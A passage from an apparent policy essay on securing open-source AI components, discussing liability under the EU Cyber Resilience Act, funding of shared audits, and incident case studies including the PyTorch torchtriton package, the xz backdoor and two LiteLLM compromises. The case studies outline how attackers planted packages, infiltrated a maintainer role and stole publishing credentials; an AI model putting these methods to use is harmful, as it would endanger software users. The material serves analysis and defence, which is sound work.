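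Holding Anyscale to a steward's duties would have changed little. It answered the reports publicly within days and fixed four of the five flaws, so it could probably have satisfied a rule about handling vulnerabilities without adding authentication. The CRA requires more of manufacturers, whose products must be secure by default. But the Commission considers a company that publishes a free edition alongside a paid one to be only the steward of the free edition. Ray has since joined the PyTorch Foundation, so Anyscale may not be its steward today.

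A duty on company releasers to set safe defaults would have required Anyscale to add authentication or, as Carpenter suggested, block outside connections until a user allowed them. It would not have protected everyone, because a new default does nothing for people who don't upgrade. Users also seem to have caused some of the exposure themselves, since Saglam's advice in 2026 included searching configuration files for settings that open the dashboard, Ray's control page, to other machines.

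Whether Anyscale would have been liable under Choi's proposal is less clear. By November 2023 it had documented its design and given reasons for it, so a court might well have found no gross negligence. By the end of March 2024 it knew of reports that attackers were breaking into clusters, yet the free version went another 20 months without authentication. That period would be harder to defend, especially as Anyscale already protected its own services. Meyers and Gibert's exception would not apply, because nobody in the dispute accused Anyscale of malice.

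### Whether a stated use should discharge the duty

Anyscale's defence depends on a statement of intended use. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the company maintains that Ray is "not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

Such a statement should count in the releaser's favor. A releaser can't test every possible use, and a clear warning lets users take precautions or choose another component. A company that read Anyscale's warning and still connected its cluster to the internet would have little reason to blame Anyscale. The warehouse worker, however, never saw the warning and couldn't have acted on it.

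Choi addresses a similar problem in a proposed safe harbour for academic code. A "research only" label would not be enough, because other developers ignore labels when research code sits next to everything else on a code host. Choi would rather protect code that researchers publish on a separate platform. The protection might also end if the code became part of a widely used system. Choi's example is TinyImages, an academic image collection that became essential for training image recognition systems. Its creators withdrew it after finding troubling flaws. The question of when protection should end also arises for LAION-5B, another image dataset released for research.

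How people use a component should therefore matter as well as what its releaser intended. The CRA takes this approach with manufacturers, who must assess the risks of both intended and reasonably foreseeable use.

When a company releases a component with a statement of intended use, the user should answer for what only the user controls, such as the firewall around a cluster or the braking distance of a robot. But the company should still answer for an unsafe default once it knows that many users ignore the statement, if it can easily change that default. By March 2024 at the latest, Anyscale had good reason to think that many users were ignoring its statement. For an individual who publishes code for free, a clear statement should be enough, because they may have no time to do more.

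### Whether companies would stop releasing software

A duty can exempt volunteers and cover only the default settings of components that companies publish. The exemption matters because the usual objection, that any duty will discourage people from publishing, is a serious one for volunteers. Sharma recounts that some threatened to abandon popular projects when package hosts merely required two-factor authentication.

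Companies have more reason to keep releasing open-source components. A free library can bring customers to a paid service, and a few hundred hours of work on defaults is unlikely to outweigh that benefit. A duty limited to defaults is also easier to plan for than liability for every bug, because a company can review its settings before a release and record why it chose them.

Some companies would still try to avoid the duty. One could hand its library to a foundation while its engineers kept making the decisions, or have an employee publish it under their own name. The law could reduce this by taking into account who controls the releases, as the Commission's guidance on the CRA already does. A revenue threshold would protect new companies but leave some widely used libraries uncovered.

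People will also disagree about which default is safe. Stopping with an error may be right for a serving library on a test computer, but it could be dangerous on a moving robot that has no other way to detect people. The start-up could choose the safest setting for most users and explain when to change it, but the robot company would still have to check that the setting suited its robot.

A duty on default settings would not apply to silent bugs like those in PyTorch's compiler, because nobody chose them as settings. PyTorch's maintainers are best placed to fix the official version, but finding such bugs takes specialist work that the duty would not fund.

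## The case for paying for assurance as shared infrastructure

A government or a group of companies could pay for the specialist work that a duty on default settings would leave undone. Finding a silent bug in PyTorch's compiler costs the same whether ten companies use PyTorch or ten thousand, and one repair to the official version helps them all. A published audit of an open-source library is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily exclude people who don't pay. Markets tend to supply too few public goods because each user would rather someone else paid.

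### Why each company waits

Suppose 1,000 companies build the same serving library into their products. The table compares two ways of checking it, and all the numbers are invented.

| Invented figures, in hours | Every company checks alone | The companies share one audit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | 0 | 600 |
| Work at each company | 60 | 10 |
| Work at all 1,000 companies | 60,000 | 10,000 |
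| Total | 60,000 | 10,600 |

The shared audit saves 49,400 hours, or 82% of the work. With these figures, it saves time once the library has 13 users. It can also go deeper, since the auditors have ten times as long as an engineer at any one company. Each company still has to do the last ten hours itself. For example, only the robot company can check that the library draws its boxes in the right place with the robot's camera and settings.

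These savings don't guarantee that anyone will pay for the audit. If all the companies split the work, each contributes 0.6 hours and spends 10.6 hours in total. A company that refuses to contribute can still read the published results, so it spends only 10 hours. A company that funds the whole audit spends 610 hours, about ten times the 60 it would spend on its own check, so each company does best by waiting for the others. If too many wait, there is no audit, and every company has to do its own check or skip it. Many probably skip it, since only about a third of manufacturers in Lawson's survey said they regularly assessed their components.

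The example overstates the advantage of a shared audit in two ways. First, a thousand engineers working separately would not all look in the same places, so one of them might find a bug that the auditors missed. That would help the other companies only if the engineer's employer passed the finding on, and just 19% of the surveyed manufacturers already sent security fixes upstream. Second, an audit goes out of date, but having the auditors spend another 100 hours on each of the next twelve releases would add 1,200 hours, which is still small compared with the saving.

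### What the existing funds pay for

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency invests public money in software that other software depends on, such as programming libraries and package managers. When choosing projects for its *Sovereign Tech Fund*, the agency considers how widely other projects use a component, which parts of society rely on it, and whether important work on it goes undone for lack of money. It also consults outside experts. The process takes about six months, and the proposed work must cost more than €50,000. According to Interoperable Europe, the fund had invested about €23.5 million in more than 60 projects by late 2024, an average of at most about €390,000 each.

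The volunteer who maintains the robot's parser could apply, but €50,000 pays for far more work than someone with an hour or two a month can do. The rules allow outside specialists to do the work if the maintainer endorses them, but the maintainer would still have to review their changes.

The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Resilience* describes a separate programme that offers security audits of widely used components and pays projects a bounty for each responsibly reported vulnerability they fix. The bounty is a sensible addition, because users remain exposed to any flaw that an audit finds but nobody fixes.

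Alpha-Omega, part of the Linux Foundation, spends companies' money in a similar way. Its grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools, according to AWS, one of its funders. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million. Many go to organisations that look after a lot of software. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes security training at the Eclipse Foundation and a new system for releasing software securely, which six project committees at the Apache Software Foundation were testing.

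GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives small sums to many projects. Each project gets $10,000, and its maintainers attend three weeks of security training. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the first three sessions supported 138 projects with $1.38 million. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* (August 2026) reports that a fourth session added 50 projects and more than $500,000.

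The third session is the most relevant to AI. It included the main version of Python, the data libraries pandas and SciPy, the software behind PyPI, and ImageMagick, which reads and converts picture files much as the robot's parser does. GitHub describes all 67 projects in that session as critical to AI, but this overstates the importance of some of them, such as an e-book manager and an Android mail program.

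AI companies have also begun to contribute. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF will manage the money, which is mainly meant to help maintainers cope with a flood of vulnerability reports, many of them from AI tools. Lawson found 394% more CVEs across 14,204 projects in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though wider tracking probably explains some of the rise.

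The companies are therefore paying to relieve a problem that their own products help cause. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", but that OpenSSF has the resources to help overworked maintainers sort and process the reports. Some of the support isn't cash. In *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub promises its own fund another $5.5 million in money and credits for Azure, the cloud service of its owner, Microsoft.

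### What the money has achieved

The funds have supported a lot of completed work. The *2025 Annual Report* of OSTIF, the non-profit that organises the German agency's audits, counts 24 published audits and 231 findings that affected security, or nearly ten per audit. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* says that projects in the first two sessions fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities that GitHub's scanner had detected. Over three sessions, participants also published 191 new CVEs and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords left in public code.

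These figures show that paid auditors and trained maintainers find and fix flaws, but not how much safer the software became. A project may publish more CVEs because it is looking harder or because its code is worse. GitHub also chose maintainers who were willing to spend three weeks on security, and some of them would have fixed part of the list anyway. A fund with more good applicants than places could measure the effect better by drawing lots, then comparing the projects that got in with those that didn't.

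Most of this money buys security work. A silent bug in PyTorch's compiler would not count towards any of these totals. The German fund's rules allow any work that maintains or improves a component, which is broad enough to cover tests for such bugs. But the rules refer to technologies, code and documentation, and none of their examples is a dataset.

### The EU's plan and its budget

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission published an Open Source Strategy as part of a package on technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run its digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers. The strategy proposes an Open Source Maintenance Instrument, which would pay for the upkeep and security of essential components and give Europe the capacity to develop its own copies of projects.

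The Commission plans to list the open-source software and infrastructure on which Europe most dangerously depends, to help decide what is essential. The EU's cybersecurity agency would help compile the list, which would build on the CRA. Under that law, authorities can ask manufacturers for their SBOMs and combine them to see which components are most widely used. This could reveal an obscure library that thousands of products share.

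The method has gaps that matter for AI. SBOMs become compulsory only in December 2027, and they may leave out indirect dependencies, such as a parser bundled in another library. They would also omit the robot's training framework, image dataset and evaluation tool, because these are not in the product.

The Commission estimates that the public and private sectors "will need to" mobilise €2 billion over seven years for everything in the strategy. This figure is often quoted as what the strategy is worth, but it is an estimate of need, not a budget. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) points out that the strategy isn't binding and criticises its lack of concrete goals, milestones and secure funding.

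Most of the money the EU has already committed goes to building new software. The largest programme for small projects, the Next Generation Internet initiative, has supported more than 1,700 of them since 2018, according to the annexes to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026).

| Measure | Status in 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Next Generation Internet | Running; current projects end by 2027 | About €190 million since 2018 |
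| Open Internet Stack, its successor, and related research calls | Funded for 2026–2027 | €41.3 million |
| Attestations under the CRA | Contractor hired to help develop them; no programme yet | No figure given |
| Open Source Maintenance Instrument | Announced | No budget of its own |
| List of critical dependencies | Announced | No budget of its own |
| Backup copies of critical code and packages | Announced | No budget of its own |

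In August 2026, the European Commission's online summary, *Open source strategy*, still listed the instrument as something to create. In *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source to the Test*, Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026) give €350 million as a conservative estimate of the cost of a maintenance fund. That would be just over a sixth of the €2 billion, and the instrument would have to compete for that money with business accelerators, training and much else. Any large sum depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. Meanwhile, the Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium of member states, is piloting a European version of the German fund.

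The Commission will track what share of the listed dependencies the instrument supports, but it has set no target. The plan's goal of European independence may also divert money from safety. For example, the fund could pay for a European alternative to PyTorch instead of paying someone to look for silent bugs in PyTorch itself, which would do more to make robots safe.

### More contributors and better security scores

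Lawson's report offers the largest dataset in favour of investing upstream. For 12,863 important open-source projects, it compares the number of organisations that contribute to each project with a security score from CLOMonitor, a tool that automatically checks whether a project follows recommended practices. The Spearman correlation between the two is 0.57. It would be 1 if ranking the projects by number of contributing organisations and by security score gave the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

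A correlation of 0.57 is fairly strong for data of this kind. The correlation with a second measure of good practice, OpenSSF's Best Practices score, is 0.40. Lawson concludes that manufacturers who support upstream projects are investing directly in their own compliance.

The data don't measure money, so they can't support that conclusion. An organisation counts if it contributes to a project, and a company that pays for an audit without contributing code might not count. The link between contributions and security could also have other causes. Companies may prefer to build on projects that already have good security. Foundations often attract several companies to a project and also require it to adopt a security policy, which would raise both numbers.

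Project size may also explain the link between organisations and security, because a big, valuable project attracts more companies and has more people to look after security. Lawson reports a correlation of 0.52 between the number of organisations and the estimated cost of rewriting the project. Partial correlation estimates how much of a link would remain among projects with similar rewriting costs, but calculating it requires the correlation between cost and security, which Lawson doesn't give. If that were 0.5, the link between organisations and security would fall from 0.57 to about 0.42. It could fall to zero only if the correlation between cost and security were above 1, which is impossible. Rewriting cost alone therefore can't account for the whole link, provided that all the correlations describe the same projects, but it is only a rough measure of a project's importance.

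The score also measures habits rather than results. A project can publish a security policy, review every change and still contain a serious flaw, and neither score would reveal that a compiler returns wrong numbers. The same dataset shows where modest sums might help, though. On OpenSSF's automated checks, the projects scored an average of 79% for fixing known vulnerabilities, but 31% for having a security policy and 1% for signing their releases, which lets users detect altered files. A few days of paid help could get a project a security policy or signed releases.

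### Popular projects and short grants

Critics worry that funders choose projects they have heard of. Grace (2025), in *Opportunity*, a notice on the fundraising site Open Collective, says that GitHub's fund looks for projects that are actively maintained and widely used. GitHub contacted evcc, a project that manages electric-car charging, before it applied, according to evcc's *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (2026). GitHub is unlikely to contact a neglected parser several layers down in other people's software, and the lack of maintenance that leaves the parser needing help may also make it ineligible.

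The funds do reach some obscure components. GitHub's third session included rimraf and node-lru-cache, small JavaScript utilities that many developers use without having chosen them. The German fund favours applicants that lack other funding. A funder could go further and rank components by how many products depend on them and how few people maintain them, then approach the maintainers itself. Starting from the EU's list, even with its gaps, would be better than waiting for applications.

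The money also runs out. Of the Next Generation Internet projects, 74% carried on after their first grant, but only 32% secured renewed or additional funding. Public funds depend on politics too. In 2025, the Sovereign Tech Agency warned applicants of delays of up to several months because Germany's parliament had not passed a budget before the election.

One-off grants suit audits and new tools, but funders who want continuing repairs need to commit for several years. SciPy's maintainers say that the GitHub programme took them from no security scanning to scans of every line of code at every change. Those scans can continue after the course ends, although someone still has to read the results. A security engineer stops work when the salary ends, but a warehouse robot that relies on the code may stay in use for a decade.

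### Whether sellers should pay into the fund

A robot company that checks nothing and contributes nothing benefits from a public audit as much as its careful competitors do. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should cover a cost that the company could add to its prices. Some of the lobbying for public funding gives them more reason to ask. In *Ein Europäischer Sovereign Tech Fund*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, Reda (2026) argues on GitHub's behalf for a European fund. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, builds open-source components into products it sells and would save money if the public paid to maintain those components, though both companies also contribute to Alpha-Omega.

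One reply is that an extra user adds nothing to the cost of an audit, and that the people who work beside a careless company's robots need protection too. Free-riding does harm if it stops others from paying, or if the company treats the audit as a reason to skip its own ten hours. Keeping the seller's due diligence and liability in place addresses the risk of skipped work. Gates and colleagues cite a study finding that each euro of public investment in open source returns four to five euros to the European economy. That figure covers open source in general and is weak evidence about audits, and OpenForum Europe, which employs Gates and colleagues, co-wrote the study.

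A levy would deal with the first problem by making every seller contribute. The sums could be small. The Commission says the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services. A levy of 0.02% on that spending would raise about €53 million a year, or €370 million over seven years, slightly more than Gates and colleagues' estimate for a maintenance fund. At the same rate, a robot company with €20 million in sales would pay €4,000 a year. Many companies already spend far more than that on private copies of open-source code.

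The Commission has not proposed a levy for its Maintenance Instrument. The closest idea under discussion is to let stewards sell attestations, which the Open Source Initiative has promoted as a source of income. The strategy promises to speed up attestations but doesn't mention using them to raise money. The Open Source Initiative also asked for an advantage in public tenders for companies that contribute to the components they use, and for guidance on making contributions tax-deductible. The strategy includes neither. Such incentives would reward companies that contribute, but other companies could still pay nothing.

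Under a levy based only on sales, a company with few open-source components would pay as much as one with the same sales that used thousands, but a levy based on the number of components would give companies a reason to leave some off their SBOMs. Sales are harder to hide, so they are probably the better basis. Companies whose engineers repair components upstream could deduct that work from what they owe, but only for repairs that maintainers had accepted. Otherwise, companies could earn the deduction by sending volunteers hundreds of trivial changes to review.

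## Who could have stopped the known failures of AI libraries

People who hold these four views disagree about who can prevent a failure in a component, who can detect one, whether volunteers would keep publishing under a legal duty, and who should pay. If a robot company could spot a malicious update before installing it, the case for leaving the duty with sellers would be stronger. If no one but the library's releaser could have stopped the update from going out, the releaser needs a duty too.

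Who should pay is partly a question of fairness, which incidents can't settle. Prevention and detection are easier to study because several security failures since 2022 have left detailed records. These failures aren't a representative sample, since investigators write up attacks on popular libraries, while a silent bug that makes a detector slightly worse may never be reported. One of the failures was in xz, a general compression library. It matters here because most AI training runs on Linux, and Linux systems rely heavily on xz.

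### A name that PyTorch had not registered

PyTorch's developers publish stable versions and a "nightly" version, which they rebuild every day from the latest code. In December 2022, the nightly version needed a component called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. They had not registered that name on PyPI, which let a stranger upload a malicious package under it. Python's installer gave priority to the package on PyPI over the one on PyTorch's server. People who used the installer to get the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the stranger's package, which could copy private files off the computer once a program loaded it.

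PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December, but its statement doesn't name whoever noticed it. The developers withdrew the affected versions, renamed the component and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

PyTorch could have protected everyone by registering the name beforehand, which would have taken a few minutes. PyPI could not have known that an unused name belonged to PyTorch. A steward's duties under the CRA would not have prompted PyTorch's foundation to register the name. A robot company could have protected itself by training only with stable versions, which the attack did not affect.

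### The helpful newcomer at xz

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. Debian and Ubuntu are Linux distributions, which collect thousands of components into a complete operating system. One volunteer had maintained xz since 2009.

In October 2021, a newcomer began sending improvements to an open-source project under what was probably a false name. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the next two and a half years from 1,020 code changes, 307 mailing-list messages and records of activity on GitHub. The newcomer reviewed code, corrected documentation, supplied translations and answered users' questions. Other accounts, probably invented, pressed the maintainer to accept more help. By the end of 2022, the newcomer was publishing releases. Only eight of the newcomer's changes were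 malicious, all in early 2024. The hidden backdoor they added to two releases would have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers.

The backdoor came to light because it slowed logins. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a message to a security mailing list, that a login took about 0.8 seconds with the bad version installed and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund, a database developer at Microsoft and not a security researcher, had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. By then the bad releases had reached test versions of some distributions, but few ordinary users. Przymus and Durieux know of nobody who exploited the backdoor.

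*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) considers which safeguards might have stopped the attack on xz. One is requiring a second person to approve each change. That would have helped little, because the second person was the attacker and the only other reviewer was a volunteer who had described the project as an unpaid hobby.

The backdoor would probably also have stayed inactive if the distributions had built their copies directly from the public source code. They built instead from the archive that maintainers package by hand for each release, and the attacker had added a necessary part of the attack only to that archive. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used the automatic copy of the public source. For nine packages, they couldn't tell where the code had come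 from. An attacker with years to prepare could have planned around a rule requiring builds from public source, but would have had to hide more of the attack in code that others could see.

Money might have helped too. Lins and colleagues argue that paid maintainers have more time for review and less need to hand sensitive tasks to people they barely know. The timing would have mattered, though, because by 2023 the attacker was doing most of the work on xz, and a funder looking for the most active developer could have paid the attacker.

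### Unsafe code copied between serving frameworks

In November 2025, Oligo, the security company that had also reported the attacks on Ray, described a flaw shared by several frameworks for serving language models. Their code accepted messages over a network in a format that can carry hidden instructions, as some model files can. An attacker who could reach the part of the system that received these messages could take over the system.

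Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, and Meta switched to a safer format in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly the same code in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, Modular's Max Server, vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied some of it from one project to another, and one SGLang file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. By the time Oligo published its findings, Nvidia and Modular had fixed their frameworks, and vLLM had switched its default to a newer design without the flaw. SGLang's fix was incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve remained unfixed.

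Each releaser could have prevented the flaw in its own framework by choosing a safer format, and a duty on companies to set safe defaults would have covered that choice. Copied code is a harder problem, because a repair to the original doesn't reach the copies. Developers who use another project as a component can receive its new version, but those who paste in a file lose that connection, and the original developers may not know that the copy exists. Article 13(6) of the CRA would not help much, because it requires a manufacturer to tell the maintainer of the component it uses, not everyone who has copied from that component. A shared audit fits this case well, since one team that knows the flaw can search every framework for it, as Oligo did.

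### How a scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program use more than a hundred language models through one interface. The company that maintains it offers a free edition and sells an enterprise one. A warehouse robot would have little use for LiteLLM, but the robot company might run it in other software, on computers that also have access to the detector's weights.

LiteLLM's automated release process ran Trivy, an open-source tool made by the company Aqua Security to find security flaws. Trend Micro explains that scanners are dangerous targets because they need broad access to whatever they scan, including settings that hold passwords. In early 2026, attackers compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a credential for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

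On 24 March, the attackers used the credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, 13 minutes apart, bypassing the company's release process. These versions stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a robot company that read every line of it would have found nothing wrong.

As with xz, a mistake by the attackers gave them away. According to Integrity360, a security company, a bug in the malware crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose staff investigated. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, describes how Callum McMahon used Anthropic's AI model Claude to confirm the problem and find the right address for reporting it to PyPI, the package host. The attackers meanwhile flooded the public discussion on GitHub with spam and used a stolen maintainer account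 to close it. It therefore mattered that users could also report the problem to PyPI, whose accounts the attackers did not control. PyPI received 13 such reports.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's two leaders, Dholakia and Jaff, both give about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It also received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a 40-minute exposure would have ended before that report.

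In that time, the bad versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were set to take the newest version. The download count overstates the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

LiteLLM could have prevented the attack most directly, by keeping its publishing credential where the Trivy scanner couldn't reach it. It could also have used PyPI's short-lived credentials, which it adopted afterwards. Aqua Security could have prevented the attack earlier by protecting Trivy. PyPI's two-factor authentication didn't stop the attack because a stored publishing credential works without anyone logging in. To fix this, PyPI could require short-lived credentials for its most popular packages, though some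 projects use build services that don't support them.

Shared funding paid for part of the response. Alpha-Omega supports the posts of the two security specialists at the Python Software Foundation who worked with LiteLLM on the recovery.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published another malicious version.

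*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the release to May, when someone at the company mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Colleagues noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October, an attacker used the key to reach a credential that gave control of all the company's code on GitHub.

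A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company was publishing more often than usual, so it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers approve a release. The attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have switched the rule off anyway, but that would have left more obvious traces.

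LiteLLM learned of the bad version after about 80 minutes, and PyPI froze it about 25 minutes later. Copies in another format stayed up for almost another hour while the company woke the people who could remove them. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

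The valid signature would have reassured a careful buyer, but a signature shows only that a file came through the releaser's process. It doesn't protect buyers once an attacker controls that process. Revoking one key in May would have blocked the attacker's way in.

The CRA would have put its heavier duties on the wrong edition of LiteLLM, the paid one. The free edition spread the malware in the October attack, and LiteLLM reports that customers on its private enterprise release escaped. If the same thing happened after December 2027, the free edition would probably come under only a steward's light duties.

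### Faults that no attacker caused

LiteLLM also publishes reports on its ordinary defects. For six days in July 2026, two versions broke a feature that gives some customers a discount when a model processes the same text again. The answers were still correct and no error appeared, but daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the problem.

In September, a defect made LiteLLM use more and more memory when two other services failed at once. Three days before a stable release, someone had correctly reported a problem in that part of the code. The developers finished a fix the next day but left it out of the release. An enterprise customer's servers then ran out of memory, and thousands of requests failed.

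In both cases, customers noticed the fault because they had real traffic and bills, but only LiteLLM could have kept it out of the release. An update to the robot's serving library could make the detector miss people at the edge of the picture without raising anyone's bill. The robot company may then learn of the fault only after an accident, unless it tests the new version on pictures with known answers.

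### Who could have acted

The table covers the five security failures and the September defect. The last column gives the duty that would most likely have prevented each one.

| Incident | Who ran the component | Where the fault entered | Who noticed | Duty most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | A foundation, with engineers from several companies | A component name left unregistered on PyPI | Not stated | On the releaser: register the names of its components |
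| xz, 2024 | One volunteer, later joined by the attacker | Eight malicious changes and an altered release archive | A database developer, through slow logins | On distributions: build from the public source; on funders: pay for a trusted second maintainer |
| Copied code in serving frameworks, 2025 | Mostly companies; vLLM and SGLang came from university research | An unsafe message format, partly pasted between projects | A security company, through research | On company releasers: use safe formats; on funders: search all the frameworks at once |
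| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A company, using another company's scanner | A publishing credential exposed through the scanner | A user, when the malware crashed a computer | On both companies: protect publishing credentials and the scanner |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The same company | A leaked key that nobody cancelled | LiteLLM became aware; how is not stated | On the releaser: cancel exposed keys and limit what each can reach |
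| LiteLLM memory defect, September 2026 | The same company | A code change, with the repair left out of the release | A customer, when servers failed | On the releaser: include repairs for known serious faults |

The releaser was in the best position to prevent most of these failures, but outsiders usually found them, and none of those outsiders had a duty to look. Freund was investigating odd behaviour on a test system, and FutureSearch's staff were working out why a computer had crashed. In either case, better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. This is a reason to pay people to examine new releases and to make it easy for anyone to report a problem, rather than expecting any single party to detect attacks.

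### Companies and overstretched volunteers

Companies run both LiteLLM and Trivy, and companies ran four of the six frameworks with the unsafe message format. By contrast, an overworked volunteer maintained xz, and discussions of open-source security often start from that kind of case.

The pattern is weak evidence about whether companies or volunteers make more mistakes, because companies publish many of the most popular AI libraries and would account for many of the known failures even if they were more careful than average. Lins and colleagues also expect that attackers could infiltrate closed-source software the way they infiltrated xz.

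The incidents do show that paid staff and paying customers don't guarantee basic precautions. LiteLLM had a director of security by October and still left a leaked key working for almost five months. A duty on companies to guard their release process would have covered both attacks on LiteLLM and the weakness in Trivy without requiring anything of volunteers. It would go further than a duty on default settings, which none of these attacks involved, but the reasoning is the same. Only the releaser can cancel its own keys, and the effort is small compared with the damage.

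A legal duty might not have changed what happened in October, since LiteLLM already knew that the key had to be removed. But the prospect of a penalty gives managers a reason to check that someone has finished such a job. For xz, a duty on companies that publish components would have achieved nothing. The useful changes would have been to alter how distributions obtained their copies and to give the volunteer trustworthy help.

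### What a buyer could have caught

A robot company could have kept out both bad LiteLLM uploads with two habits that PyPI recommends. One is to use a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every component, so that a new version arrives only when somebody asks for it. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image was safe in March because it also specified exact versions. The other habit is to set a waiting period, so that the installer ignores anything released in the last, say, three days. That would have been long enough, since both bad uploads were gone from PyPI within three hours.

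A waiting period would have helped less in other cases. The fake PyTorch component was on PyPI for about five days, so a three-day wait would have kept it out only for the first three. The first malicious version of xz was public for 33 days, and the unsafe message format stayed in some frameworks for more than a year.

Waiting to install new versions works against malicious ones because PyPI removes them. It works less well against ordinary defects, because maintainers usually leave a faulty version up and publish a better one. A company with a seven-day wait would have installed the faulty July version of LiteLLM a week late, and its installer would then have ignored the fix until it was also a week old.

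Waiting to install new releases also relies partly on other people installing them sooner. If FutureSearch had waited three days in March, someone else, perhaps one of PyPI's outside researchers, would have had to find the malware. Three days after that attack, the same campaign hit telnyx, a telephone-service library. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but the bad versions had already been available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

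Delaying updates also delays security fixes, which is becoming riskier. LiteLLM (2026) reports that anyone can now use an AI model to work out which flaw a new release fixes, so the company assumes that attacks can begin as soon as a fix is released, before any public warning. In October, it sent a critical fix privately to enterprise customers three weeks before publishing it. The flaw affected only enterprise installations, so the delay didn't put users of the free edition at risk. But LiteLLM plans to do the same for its most severe flaws and is still considering how to include people who don't pay. A buyer therefore needs to delay ordinary updates but install security fixes immediately, which PyPI says some update tools already do by default.

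The checks that the CRA suggests would have done worse. A search for known vulnerabilities finds nothing on the day of an attack. Checking xz's update history would have been misleading. Development had almost stalled before the attacker arrived, but by early 2024 xz had a second active maintainer, a new website and frequent releases, so it would have looked healthier as the attack approached.

### Why an SBOM helps more after an incident

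On the morning of 24 March, an SBOM would have listed LiteLLM under its real name and version number, with no known vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs stresses that the attackers had taken over the real package rather than publishing a lookalike, so there was no odd name to spot.

That afternoon, every company needed to know whether it had installed either bad version. LiteLLM is often an indirect dependency, so many developers couldn't answer from memory. LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that searched an organisation's build logs for the two version numbers. A company with an SBOM for every build could have looked up the answer in minutes.

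The minimum software bill of materials (SBOM) under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) would not have been enough, because it covers only a product's top-level components. The LiteLLM malware stole credentials from any computer that installed it, which might be an engineer's laptop or a build server that is not part of any product. Old inventories matter too, because once a company has updated, its current list shows only the safe version.

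Copied code is even harder to trace because an SBOM normally lists packages. It would show that a robot contained SGLang but not that SGLang contained a file from vLLM. The xz backdoor shows a similar gap. It targeted a server-login program that doesn't need xz, but Debian and other distributions had modified that program to work with another component that did need it. An inventory based on the login program's own list of requirements would have missed the connection.

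Even a complete SBOM can only show where a bad component was. Datadog advises assuming that all credentials on any computer that installed a bad version were stolen, and checking that computer for further intrusion. If one of those computers could reach the robot company's training servers, the company would have to replace its keys and then compare the detector's weights with a copy saved before 24 March.

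## Who can check an open dataset

A company that finds a malicious version of LiteLLM on its computers can delete it and install a clean one. Deleting a bad dataset achieves less, because a model already trained on it keeps what it learned. Other people may also have copies and never hear that the releaser has withdrawn the original.

Datasets also go wrong in different ways from code. The content may be bad, such as illegal pictures or pictures an attacker planted. The labels may be wrong, such as a worker labeled as a pallet. Or the coverage may be too narrow, with no pictures of people crouching, for example. A reviewer can see a wrong label, but won't notice that crouching people are missing without thinking to look for them.

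### Illegal pictures in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B for research. The dataset has about 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to a picture on the public web. It does not include the pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on them has to download them from the links.

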